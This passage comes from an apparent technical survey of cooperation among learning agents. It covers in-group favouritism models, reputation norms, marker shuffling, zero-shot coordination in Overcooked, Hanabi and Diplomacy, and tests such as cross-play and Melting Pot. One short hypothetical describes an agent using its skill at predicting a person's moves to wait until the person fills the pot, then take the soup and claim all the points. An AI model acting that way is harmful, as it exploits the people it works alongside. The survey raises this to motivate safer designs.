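The smaller group turns parochial first because its members rarely meet each other in random games, so they seldom help a member who defects against them. At p = 0.2, a parochial player in either group gains 0.4 a game from being matched with its own strategy. In random games, it loses 0.24 if it belongs to the 30% group and 0.56 if it belongs to the 70% group. The gain exceeds the loss only in the 30% group, so that group becomes parochial while the 70% group keeps defecting.

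When p is above 0.26, both groups are parochial, and players defect only against members of the other group. Players cooperate 75% of the time at p = 0.4 and 96% of the time at p = 0.9, but the higher rate occurs only because members of different groups hardly ever meet. A designer who logged only the average would think the population was almost fully cooperative, so the log should count games within and between groups separately.

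Bilancini and colleagues also point out that splitting a large group into smaller ones can raise average cooperation. If the 70% group splits into two equal halves at p = 0.2, the threshold for each half falls to 0.15, which is below p, so both halves turn parochial and average cooperation rises from 13% to 47%. Giving agents more specific markers could therefore improve a run's scores while making each agent help fewer kinds of partner.

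### Conflict between groups

In the model above, parochial players only refuse to help outsiders. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) studies active hostility. Its simulated population has 20 groups of 26 people. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to contribute to their group's public good, and parochial people are hostile to other groups. A person can be either, both or neither.

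Each generation, every group meets another. If both groups are tolerant enough, their tolerant members gain from the contact. Otherwise the meeting is hostile, and war is more likely the more unequal the two sides are. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. A defeated group also loses some of its other members, and the victors' children take the places of the dead.

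Both traits are a disadvantage within a group, because altruists give up some of their own gains to help others and parochial people miss out on peaceful contact. Even so, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile.

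War creates assortment here because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Parochial altruists mostly fight groups with fewer parochial altruists, so when they win, the benefits go disproportionately to other parochial altruists. Larger groups and more migration weaken this effect by making the groups more alike.

Choi and Bowles conclude that neither altruism nor parochialism could have survived without the other under the conditions they modeled. But they deliberately chose conditions that were hard on altruism. A group's size could change only through conquest, so a peaceful group of altruists could not grow by being more productive. The model shows that conflict can sustain altruism within groups, but other sources of assortment might sustain it without conflict.

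### Reputations within and between groups

Favouritism can also arise when nobody prefers their own group. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), players help those with good reputations, but information about individuals spreads only within each group, which is enough to produce in-group favouritism.

In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), outsiders assign the same reputation to every member of a group. Some stable populations in this model cooperate fully, and others cooperate only within groups.

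When group members share a reputation, each has little reason to help outsiders. Suppose an outsider returns each favour once, to whichever member of the helper's group it meets next. In a group of n, the helper gets the favour back with probability 1/n, so helping is worthwhile only if b/n exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the group must have fewer than three members. In larger groups, full cooperation probably depends on members also judging how others in their group treat outsiders.

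*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) combines reinforcement learning with reputations and group markers. In each interaction, one agent decides whether to give up c of its own payoff so that another agent gains b. An observer then labels the first agent good or bad according to a fixed social norm. Under stern judging, for example, the observer labels an agent good if it helps a good agent or refuses to help a bad one, and bad otherwise. The paper compares 256 norms, including some that apply different rules within and between groups.

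Depending on the norm, the population could reach fair or unfair cooperation. When the agents were independent Q-learners, fewer norms led to fair cooperation than the mathematical analysis suggested. When the benefit was low, the agents also needed some cooperators among them at the start.

Smit and Santos found that a defecting majority prevents the minority from sustaining cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority does not prevent the majority from doing so. This seems to contradict Bilancini and colleagues, who found that the smaller group turns cooperative first. The results probably differ because Smit and Santos's agents meet at random, so members of a small group rarely meet each other.

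A rough calculation shows why group size matters. An agent's reputation depends only on its latest decision, and the agent is a potential recipient about once between decisions. If only its own group ever helps it, an agent with a bad reputation loses b times that group's share of the population. With b = 3 and c = 1, a member of a 30% minority loses 0.9, which is less than the cost of helping, while a member of a 70% majority loses 2.1.

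### Learning agents with coloured partners

*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* reports the most direct reinforcement-learning experiment on markers. It tests whether agents choose partners by colour when behaviour is what matters. Six players, each purple or teal, repeatedly cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples. A boat moves fast if both rowers paddle. A rower can instead flail, which is slow but works whatever the partner does. Flailing also penalises a partner who is paddling. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which players gain by cooperating with a cooperator.

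Each learner trained with a pool of 20 frozen agents, split evenly between cooperators and defectors and, separately, between purple and teal. The relationship between colour and behaviour varied across pools, from every purple agent cooperating and every teal agent defecting to the reverse. The researchers then tested each learner with unfamiliar agents whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

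They scored partner choice with an index that is positive when an agent chooses by colour more than by behaviour. Random choice gives between −10 and 10, and choosing purely by colour gives between 28 and 48. The averages were:

| Learner has memory | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

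Every player also wore a badge that identified it throughout the episode, so a learner with memory could have tracked who paddled. Memory and longer episodes reduced discrimination, but learners from strongly biased pools still chose by colour, even with memory and eight races.

Discrimination rose roughly in proportion to the bias in the training pool, whereas the theory had predicted that any detectable bias would lead learners to choose entirely by colour. This is encouraging for designers, because even partly weakening the link between markers and behaviour should reduce discrimination.

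These learners favoured whichever colour had cooperated during training, so their bias would become parochialism only if that colour was their own group's. Because the game was a stag hunt, the experiment shows how agents come to avoid cooperative strangers, but not whether they would exploit them.

### Removing or shuffling markers

A designer can try to prevent parochialism by hiding the markers. Some support for this comes from a debate about a simulation by Hammond and Axelrod. In their model, agents interact with their neighbours and can treat their own group differently from others. Hammond and Axelrod argue that favouring one's own group lets agents sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the model and found that more cooperation evolved. Bausch also found that the original results depend on the model's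 assumptions about geography.

Removing markers has a cost when assortment is weak. Without them, an agent can only help everyone or no one, and cooperation spreads only if p exceeds c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of 70% and 30%, the model of Bilancini and colleagues gives these average rates of cooperation:

| Chance p of meeting the same strategy | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---|
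| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% |

Between 0.13 and 0.33, removing the markers would destroy what cooperation there is. A designer should therefore first raise assortment above one-third.

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2016), in *The Interplay of Cultural Aversion and Assortativity for the Emergence of Cooperation*, obtained the same condition in a model with two groups whose members can't adjust their behaviour to a partner's group. They then subtracted an amount d from each player's payoff in a mixed pair, to represent difficulties such as communicating across languages. The threshold for full cooperation becomes c/(b − βd), where β is the larger group's share. With d = 0.5 and a 70% majority, it rises from 0.33 to about 0.38. When p is between about 0.29 and 0.4, outcomes in which everyone in one group cooperates and everyone in the other defects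 are also stable, because players can avoid mixed pairs by acting like their own group. Agents from separate training runs may face a similar loss when paired if they use different conventions.

If the designer hides markers during training, the agents also don't learn to ignore markers that appear later. The designer can avoid this problem by shuffling the markers, which means leaving them visible but assigning them at random in every episode.

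Shuffling also changes which strategy wins. A parochial agent now sometimes meets another parochial agent with a different marker, and both defect. Let m be the chance that two partners have the same marker. A universal cooperator then earns more than a parochial agent by

(1 − m)(pb − c).

This is positive whenever p exceeds c/b. With fixed markers, no value of p could give universal cooperators the advantage.

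Shuffling works only if agents have no other way to identify groups, and language models might recognise each other's writing style. Explicit labels matter too. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) falsified the model-family labels that agents saw and traced the effect on cooperation to the labels themselves. Beliefs about the other group can also matter. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), language-model agents stopped favouring their own group when told the other group was human, but the bias could return when they were unsure.

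Copying can also link markers to behaviour if copies inherit both the weights and the marker. *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) models a way to mix such lineages. Each child inherits its behaviour towards insiders and its behaviour towards outsiders, each from a randomly chosen parent. In some versions, it also inherits a blend of both parents' group tags. In population-based training, it would be simpler to give each new copy a random marker.

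### Pairing agents across lineages

Another option is to make agents from different lineages play together. Random pairing isn't enough in a one-shot game, because refusing to help an outsider saves c and has no other effect. The agents would get more practice at defecting against outsiders.

The designer also has to sort these pairs by behaviour, in two steps:

1. Fix the share of games that each agent plays with other lineages, whatever its strategy. Otherwise, parochial agents can earn high scores by playing mostly with their own kind.
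2. Within those games, match agents by how they have treated outsiders, so that agents that help outsiders meet outsiders that help them.

Suppose the designer matches a share q of the cross-lineage games in this way and leaves the rest random. The probability of receiving help from an outsider is then higher by q for agents that help outsiders than for agents that don't. The helpers earn more than the others when qb exceeds c, so q must be above one-third. Each helper among Fletcher and Doebeli's bacteria had a partner with a different helping gene, which is the extreme case where q equals 1.

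The ranking must count only acts towards outsiders. With p = 0.4, a parochial member of the 70% group cooperates in 82% of its games, so ranking by total cooperation could easily make it look like a slightly unreliable universal cooperator.

This scheme needs each lineage to include some agents that help outsiders, because such an agent can't be matched with a similar one from a lineage that has none. The designer could add scripted agents that help outsiders at the start. The training algorithm also has to copy high-scoring agents, since a policy gradient based only on the current game's reward gives an agent no credit for the better partners it gets later.

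### Dropping contests between groups

If a designer ranks teams against each other and copies the winners, an agent can benefit from harming the other team. Suppose its reward is its own payoff minus a share λ of an outsider's payoff. An act that costs the agent c and takes b from the outsider changes its reward by

λb − c.

Harming the outsider therefore raises the agent's reward when λ exceeds c/b, which is one-third here. When two teams are scored on the difference between their results, λ is 1, and helping an outsider lowers the agent's reward by 4 points (b + c) instead of 1 (c).

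Scoring each team on its own total removes the incentive to do harm but doesn't create one to help. Zarov and colleagues' agents attacked the other team less over time but still put almost nothing into the common pool. In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism within groups is also rare when there is little war. A designer who drops contests may therefore need another source of assortment, such as matching by past behaviour, to maintain cooperation within teams.

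### Letting outsiders answer in kind

In the one-shot model, parochial players have an advantage because outsiders can't respond to them. If an agent meets the same outsider repeatedly, Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for reciprocity applies. Helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and later returns an extra rb on average, where r is, as before, the outsider's probability of helping after the agent helps minus its probability of helping after a refusal. Helping is therefore worthwhile when r exceeds c/b, which is one-third here.

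If every game with an outsider is long, a parochial player's advantage over a universal cooperator becomes

(1 − p)(1 − β)(c − rb)

per round. For the 70% group at p = 0.4, it changes from a gain of 0.18 when outsiders don't respond to a loss of 0.36 when they play tit-for-tat. Policy gradient can also respond to this incentive, because the outsider's response comes within the same game.

Outsiders who forgive too readily don't give the agent enough incentive to help them. If an outsider always helps after receiving help but also helps 80% of the time after a refusal, r is only 0.2, which is too low. A tit-for-tat outsider who meets the agent again 30% of the time gives an r of 0.3, which is still slightly too low.

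The outsiders must also reciprocate. If both groups are already parochial, r is zero on both sides and neither has a reason to change first. The designer can give them one by adding scripted tit-for-tat players with unfamiliar markers. In long games, even a very small share of these players can make reciprocity worthwhile, as in the mixed pool described earlier, but agents would probably need to meet them much more often than so small a share would allow to learn to reciprocate.

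Agents also need to tell individual outsiders apart. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) simulates agents with arbitrary group tags who learn from their own experience in a prisoner's dilemma. Treating outsiders as all alike was enough to produce strong in-group favouritism. The calculation for shared reputations helps explain this. If an agent repays one outsider's help by helping whichever outsider it meets next, the original helper often gets nothing back. Giving every agent a persistent identity within an episode, separate from its group marker, would help solve this.

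### Outsiders who are absent or have nothing to withhold

Reciprocity protects outsiders only if agents meet them during training. If agents train only with their own group, β is 1 and the advantage of parochialism, c(1 − p)(1 − β), is zero. A parochial agent and a universal cooperator then behave identically and earn the same rewards, so neither copying nor policy gradient can favour either one. How an agent treats its first outsider depends on how its network generalises. It might respond to the outsider's actions as it would to an insider's, or treat an unfamiliar marker as a reason to defect.

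If an agent has stopped learning by deployment, retaliation from outsiders can't change its policy. An agent that adapts within an episode might still learn to cooperate with them, but only if it learned during training to watch how partners respond, regardless of their marker. Adding a few outsiders to the training population gives the agent an incentive to treat them well if they reciprocate, but to defect against them if they don't.

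Some outsiders act the same way however an agent treats them, so r is zero even if they are present throughout training. A person who lives downstream of a factory run by agents may suffer from its pollution but have no way to reward or punish the agents. Someone who always helps will help the agent however it behaves. In both cases, the agent saves c by refusing to help and loses nothing.

Other agents can protect such outsiders by withholding help from those who mistreat them. If refusing to help an outsider lowers an agent's chance of later receiving b from an insider by more than c/b, helping is worthwhile even though the outsider gives nothing back. A social norm that counts mistreatment of outsiders as bad could have this effect, but only if other agents see the mistreatment and are willing to withhold help because of it.

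The designer can also include the outsider's payoff in the agent's reward. As with reward sharing between partners, helping is worthwhile when the weight on that payoff exceeds c/b. This works even if the outsider can't respond, but the designer needs a reasonable estimate of how the agent's actions affect people who are not players in the game.

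## Partners from outside the training population, including humans

An agent with an incentive to help an outsider can still fail to coordinate with them if the two have different habits. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination and mostly study it in games where all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by defecting. Agents that trained separately, or an agent and a person, have to work together from their first game.

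### A game with two conventions

Suppose two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and each steps to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. If the partner steps left with probability y, stepping left earns y on average and stepping right earns 1 − y. For an agent that steps left with probability x, the slope of its reward in x is therefore

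2y − 1.

In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy of itself, so both step left with the same probability (x = y). Training moves this probability toward 1 if it starts at 0.51 and toward 0 if it starts at 0.49, so the random starting weights determine whether the copies end up always stepping left or always stepping right. Once they settle on either convention, neither copy can gain by changing alone.

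Every run ends with a perfect score of 1. In cross-play, two agents from separate runs share a convention only half the time, so they average 0.5.

Suppose each agent can also stop to let the other pass, which earns each of them 0.8 if both stop and nothing otherwise. The best self-play policies never stop, because passing successfully earns 1. Two strangers would do better to stop, since guessing a side earns them only 0.5 on average. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a small card game that likewise has two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

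Another solution is to play several rounds. Against a partner that always steps to the same side, an agent can guess once and then match it, which earns 9.5 on average over ten rounds. A training pool that contains both kinds of partner rewards this behaviour. But if two agents that do this meet and guess differently, each copies the other's last step, and they keep colliding. Practice with frozen partners doesn't prepare an agent for a partner that also adapts, as people do.

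### Early experiments in Overcooked and Hanabi

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points per soup. In one ring-shaped kitchen, they must walk in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, or they block each other.

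Carroll and colleagues compared self-play and population-based training with training alongside a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained one network to imitate half of the recordings. They trained a second network on the other half and used it as a held-out partner. The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the held-out partner.

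Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In the ring, the self-play and population-trained agents kept walking into people until the people gave way. Copying the best agents also copies their conventions, which is probably why population-based training didn't help.

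Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints. Self-play agents invent private codes, such as using one colour hint to mean "discard your first card". In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues prevented many of these codes by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game, so that codes that depend on a particular colour stop working.

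They trained 12 agents with each method, some of which also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable:

| Training | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' results look almost identical in self-play. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a strong self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so this cross-play score greatly overstated how well it would play with people.

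Other-Play requires the designer to list the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. This is easy for card colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general. They got competitive results without using symmetries, by training a sequence of policies at the same time, each responding to the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, including some that are not relabellings.

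### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, returned to Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from different random weights.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each: one untrained, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one fully trained.
3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

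The separate runs supply partners with different conventions, and the older copies supply less skilled partners. The new agent and a held-out model of human play together delivered 10.6 soups per game when the pool included older copies, compared with 4.7 when it contained only fully trained copies. Increasing the number of separate runs from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 runs raised them only to 10.8.

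In a trial with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents from self-play, from a jointly trained population or from training with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, although their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was barely significant. It may have succeeded partly because people often stood still, as untrained agents often do but fully trained agents rarely do.

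The partners in Fictitious Co-Play's training pool do the task in different ways, but they all aim for the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

These early methods now serve mainly as baselines. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately made the partners' conventions different. In a trial with 25 people in the ring kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to score higher than an expert human partner did. More recent methods vary the task, either alone or along with the partners.

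### Varying the tasks instead of the partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy in self-play but changed the task in every game. An agent trained in a fixed kitchen can memorise a sequence such as "go to the third square and interact", but when the kitchen keeps changing, it has to respond to where the pots, the dishes and its partner are.

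The first test of Cross-Environment Cooperation used a small grid game with two conventions. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn points for each step they spend on different green squares. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.93 with partners from separate training runs in a layout none of them had seen. A player that responded perfectly would score about 0.96. Self-play agents failed even in the layout they had trained on. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better there but failed when the squares moved.

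Adding a second pair of squares doubled the number of valid solutions, and the score for training on varied tasks fell to 0.40. That was still higher than the scores for a population-based method (0.25) and self-play (0.08), but varied tasks helped much less than before.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens, and kept the five standard kitchens out of training. Agents trained in the generated kitchens still did better in cross-play in the five standard kitchens than agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its moves.

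Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score when that person has a poor plan.

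### Combining varied tasks and partners

Training on varied tasks doesn't remove conventions entirely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*) used a game with two goals, in which both players must go to the same one. Agents trained only on varied tasks coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both the goal locations and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied tasks and varied partners.

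This newer method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six agents by self-play in varied kitchens and keeps early, middle and late copies of each. A new agent then trains with these frozen copies, also in varied kitchens. It also learns to predict the game's next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. Removing the prediction task lowered scores in cross-play.

In a trial with 73 people, each person played one short game with each of six types of agent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that their agents scored significantly higher than the other five types, which included Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated the team's agents the most adaptive. The trial didn't include E3T, so we can't tell from it whether E3T or the team's method scores higher with people.

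Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. When they made half of the partner's moves random, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Consistent partners with different habits may be more useful than unpredictable ones, but the prediction task could also explain why the later attempt worked.

Training with partners that disagree more doesn't always produce a better agent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each pool acted in the same situations. The measure was 0.30 for their own pool, 0.31 for a Fictitious Co-Play pool and 0.43 for the pool with deliberately different conventions. Yet the agent trained with that last pool scored lower with people.

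Most of these trials test only brief first meetings. *CooT* (2025), however, had 36 people play eight games in a row with each agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games to study adaptation within a game, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies, while the performance of people paired with an AI stayed roughly constant. A high score in the first game may therefore be a poor guide to how well a partnership would develop.

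### Diplomacy: conventions among rivals

In Overcooked and Hanabi, everyone wins or loses together. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players need temporary allies to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the version used here, they can't send messages, so they have to signal through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which needs no allies. In the full seven-player game, where the average score is 14.3%, a single DORA agent scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORA agents.

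Agents from two separate DORA runs were just as incompatible. One agent scored only 3% to 8% when playing with six from the other run. An attack often works only if one player's order exactly matches an ally's supporting order, so an agent that expects a different move wastes its order.

The obvious remedy is to start from a policy that imitates people and continue with self-play. But self-play then drifts away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the human policy as an anchor throughout training. Each player maximises

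expected reward − λ × (distance from the human policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger λ keeps a player closer to human play.

The corridor game shows why this helps. Suppose people step left 90% of the time. With λ = 0, self-play can settle on either side. Once λ exceeds about 0.18, stepping right is no longer a stable outcome, so every run settles on the left. At λ = 0.2, the agent steps left over 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

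The resulting agent, Diplodocus, trained with players whose λ varied, to represent people who depart from common habits to different degrees. It used a low λ for its own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. They also tested the agents in a mixed population of other programs:

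| Agent | Use of human data | Score among people | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout training | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout, with some players held less tightly | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Best response to a model that imitates people | 23% | 18% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | Not tested | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The scores in games with people have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DNVI's result suggests that human data helps much less when training uses it only as a starting point.

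Three expert players, who judged the Diplomacy games without knowing which agent was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But the players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so Diplodocus could only gain points if other players lost them. Its success therefore shows that it could predict people and coordinate with them when that was useful, but not that it made them better off.

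### Choosing partners for training

A designer can draw on five sources of variety:

| Source | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | Different conventions | A full training run for each partner |
| Old checkpoints | Less skilled partners | Almost nothing, since the runs already produce them |
| Models of human behaviour | Conventions that people actually use | Recorded games, and errors in the model that the agent may learn to rely on |
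| Varied tasks | Behaviour that doesn't depend on one layout | A generator of solvable tasks, and often more training |
| Real people in the loop | Preferences and learning that models miss | Participants' time and pay, and slow data collection |

Old checkpoints are the easiest to justify, because they require few extra resources and including them more than doubled deliveries with the human model in Strouse and colleagues' experiment. The value of independent seeds depends on how many conventions a task allows. In Overcooked, 32 runs were enough to outperform training with a human model. Diplomacy allows so many conventions that agents from two DORA runs could not work with each other, and human data mattered much more. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

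Human models also need more care than their simulation scores suggest. Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers added a rule that made stuck models move at random. The models also didn't learn from their partners, whereas real people learned to work with awkward agents. This may be why training with a human model gave a smaller advantage in the trial with people than in simulation.

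People are too expensive to replace simulated partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues paid each participant $11 for a session with six games of 200 steps. Their agent trained for 3 billion steps, which would cost over $27 million with human partners at that rate. Using people to correct the simulated partners makes more sense. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the human model on the new games. This could reveal preferences, like the one for tomato soup, that adding more seeds would never produce.

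For a game like Overcooked, the designer can reasonably start with varied tasks and a small pool of agents from independent seeds, including their checkpoints. If people already have strong conventions, as in Diplomacy or driving, the designer should add human data early and keep using it throughout training. In either case, the designer should keep some people out of training for the final test.

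### When helping has a cost

Training with varied partners and tasks teaches an agent how to work with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to help them when defecting earns more reward. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c whatever its partner does, so an agent could train with many different partners and still learn to defect against all of them.

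Better coordination can make an agent better at exploiting people. Suppose only the cook who delivers the soup in Overcooked receives the 20 points. An agent that learned to predict its partner's moves while training under a shared reward could use that skill to wait until the person has filled the pot, then take the soup and deliver it for all the points.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee an agent will act in line with its partners' preferences or welfare. To make helping worthwhile, a designer has to change the incentives, for example by including partners that reciprocate (as in the mixed pools described earlier) or by adding a large enough share of the partner's reward to the agent's own.

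Agents still need varied partners in training even when the incentives are changed so that they gain by helping, because their habits can still be incompatible, as in the earlier example of five Cleanup agents from separate runs.

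## Testing whom the trained agents cooperate with

An agent's average rate of cooperation depends on whom it happens to play. Suppose a designer logs 1,000 games, 900 with members of the agent's own group and 100 with outsiders who cooperate 70% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the log might show:

| Partner | Games | Agent cooperates | Agent earns per round | Partner earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
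| Own group | 900 | 96% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Outsiders | 100 | 8% | 2.02 | −0.46 |
| All | 1,000 | 87% | 1.93 | 1.68 |

The agent looks cooperative in the bottom row, but it hardly ever helps an outsider. Its own payoff doesn't show the problem, because the agent earns slightly more from outsiders than from its own group. The index of assortativity doesn't show it either, as explained earlier. The designer has to log the two kinds of partner separately and also look at what the partners earn.

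Five tests, from roughly the cheapest to the most expensive except for the last, can supply this information:

1. Cross-play: pair agents from separate training runs.
2. Held-out partners: add unfamiliar partners that cooperate, defect or reciprocate.
3. Label swaps: keep a partner's behaviour fixed and change the identity that the agent sees.
4. Trials with people: measure what both sides do and earn.
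5. Exploitability: freeze the agent and train a selfish partner against it.

### Cross-play between training runs

The designer trains several populations under the same matching scheme, each starting from different random weights, and then pairs agents both within and across runs. Each cell of a square table gives the row agent's rate of cooperation with the column agent. With five runs, the five diagonal cells cover pairs from the same run, and the other 20 cover pairs from different runs.

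High numbers on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere could mean that the agents are unwilling to help outsiders or that their habits clash. The shared-reward game described earlier and the order of moves both help separate these explanations. An agent that cooperates at once with its own run but opens with defection against every other run must be reacting to something visible before its partner acts. If cooperation starts well and then breaks down, clashing habits are more likely. For example, when one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting for the rest of the game and each average 1 a round instead of 2.

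Playing more games doesn't make up for training too few runs. With five trained runs, ten thousand games between two of them measure that pair precisely but give little evidence of how a sixth run would behave. Five runs also make only ten distinct pairs, many of which share a run, so the designer should report how much results vary between runs.

Agents from runs that differ only in their random weights are also fairly similar. The Hanabi agent that did well with such partners did much worse with people. Adding a few runs with different network designs, group markers or training partners makes the test harder and more realistic.

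### Partners that cooperate, defect or reciprocate

In cross-play, the designer controls neither agent's behaviour. Scripted partners solve this problem, as long as the agent has not trained with the same scripts. The table shows how often four kinds of agent would cooperate with three scripted outsiders over 100 rounds. The "opportunist" defects in round 2 to test any partner that cooperated in round 1, then exploits those that don't retaliate.

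| Agent | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opportunist | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Parochial agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the test used only tit-for-tat partners, the opportunist would get an almost perfect score, even though a constant cooperator loses 94 points to it. Testing with only constant cooperators would not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. The parochial agent looks like a general defector here, so its row can be interpreted only alongside its results within its own run.

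Huynh and colleagues show that self-play can be misleading without such partners. When copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the ten-round game described earlier, nearly all contributed exactly their fair share of 20 units, and every group reached the target of 120. A single copy with five partners who never contributed could not reach the target, but it still contributed about 14 units. Grok 4.20 contributed about 31, including 11 after the group was certain to fail.

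The five models played 1,000 games with scripted partners and found the most profitable response in only 186. In all 186, that response was to contribute the fair share, which most of the models tended to do anyway. The models had therefore looked cooperative in self-play without adapting much to their circumstances.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard set of tests that pair trained agents with unfamiliar partners. Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate (the map and rules of a game) with a background population of other agents. The tested agents can train in the substrate without limit, but never with the background population. The original version had 21 substrates, including Cleanup and Harvest, and about 85 scenarios.

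Writing so many partners by hand would have taken too long, so Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce them. They rewarded bots for particular events in the game, then combined the learned behaviours with short programs. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning.

The scenarios mix trained and unfamiliar agents in different proportions:

- In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
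- In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.
- In universalization mode, copies of one trained agent fill every seat. This would expose a Cleanup agent that has only learned to harvest while somebody else cleans.

Even one outside agent can affect a resident group's results. In Huynh and colleagues' game, five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in only 11 of 30 games when the sixth player was Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round.

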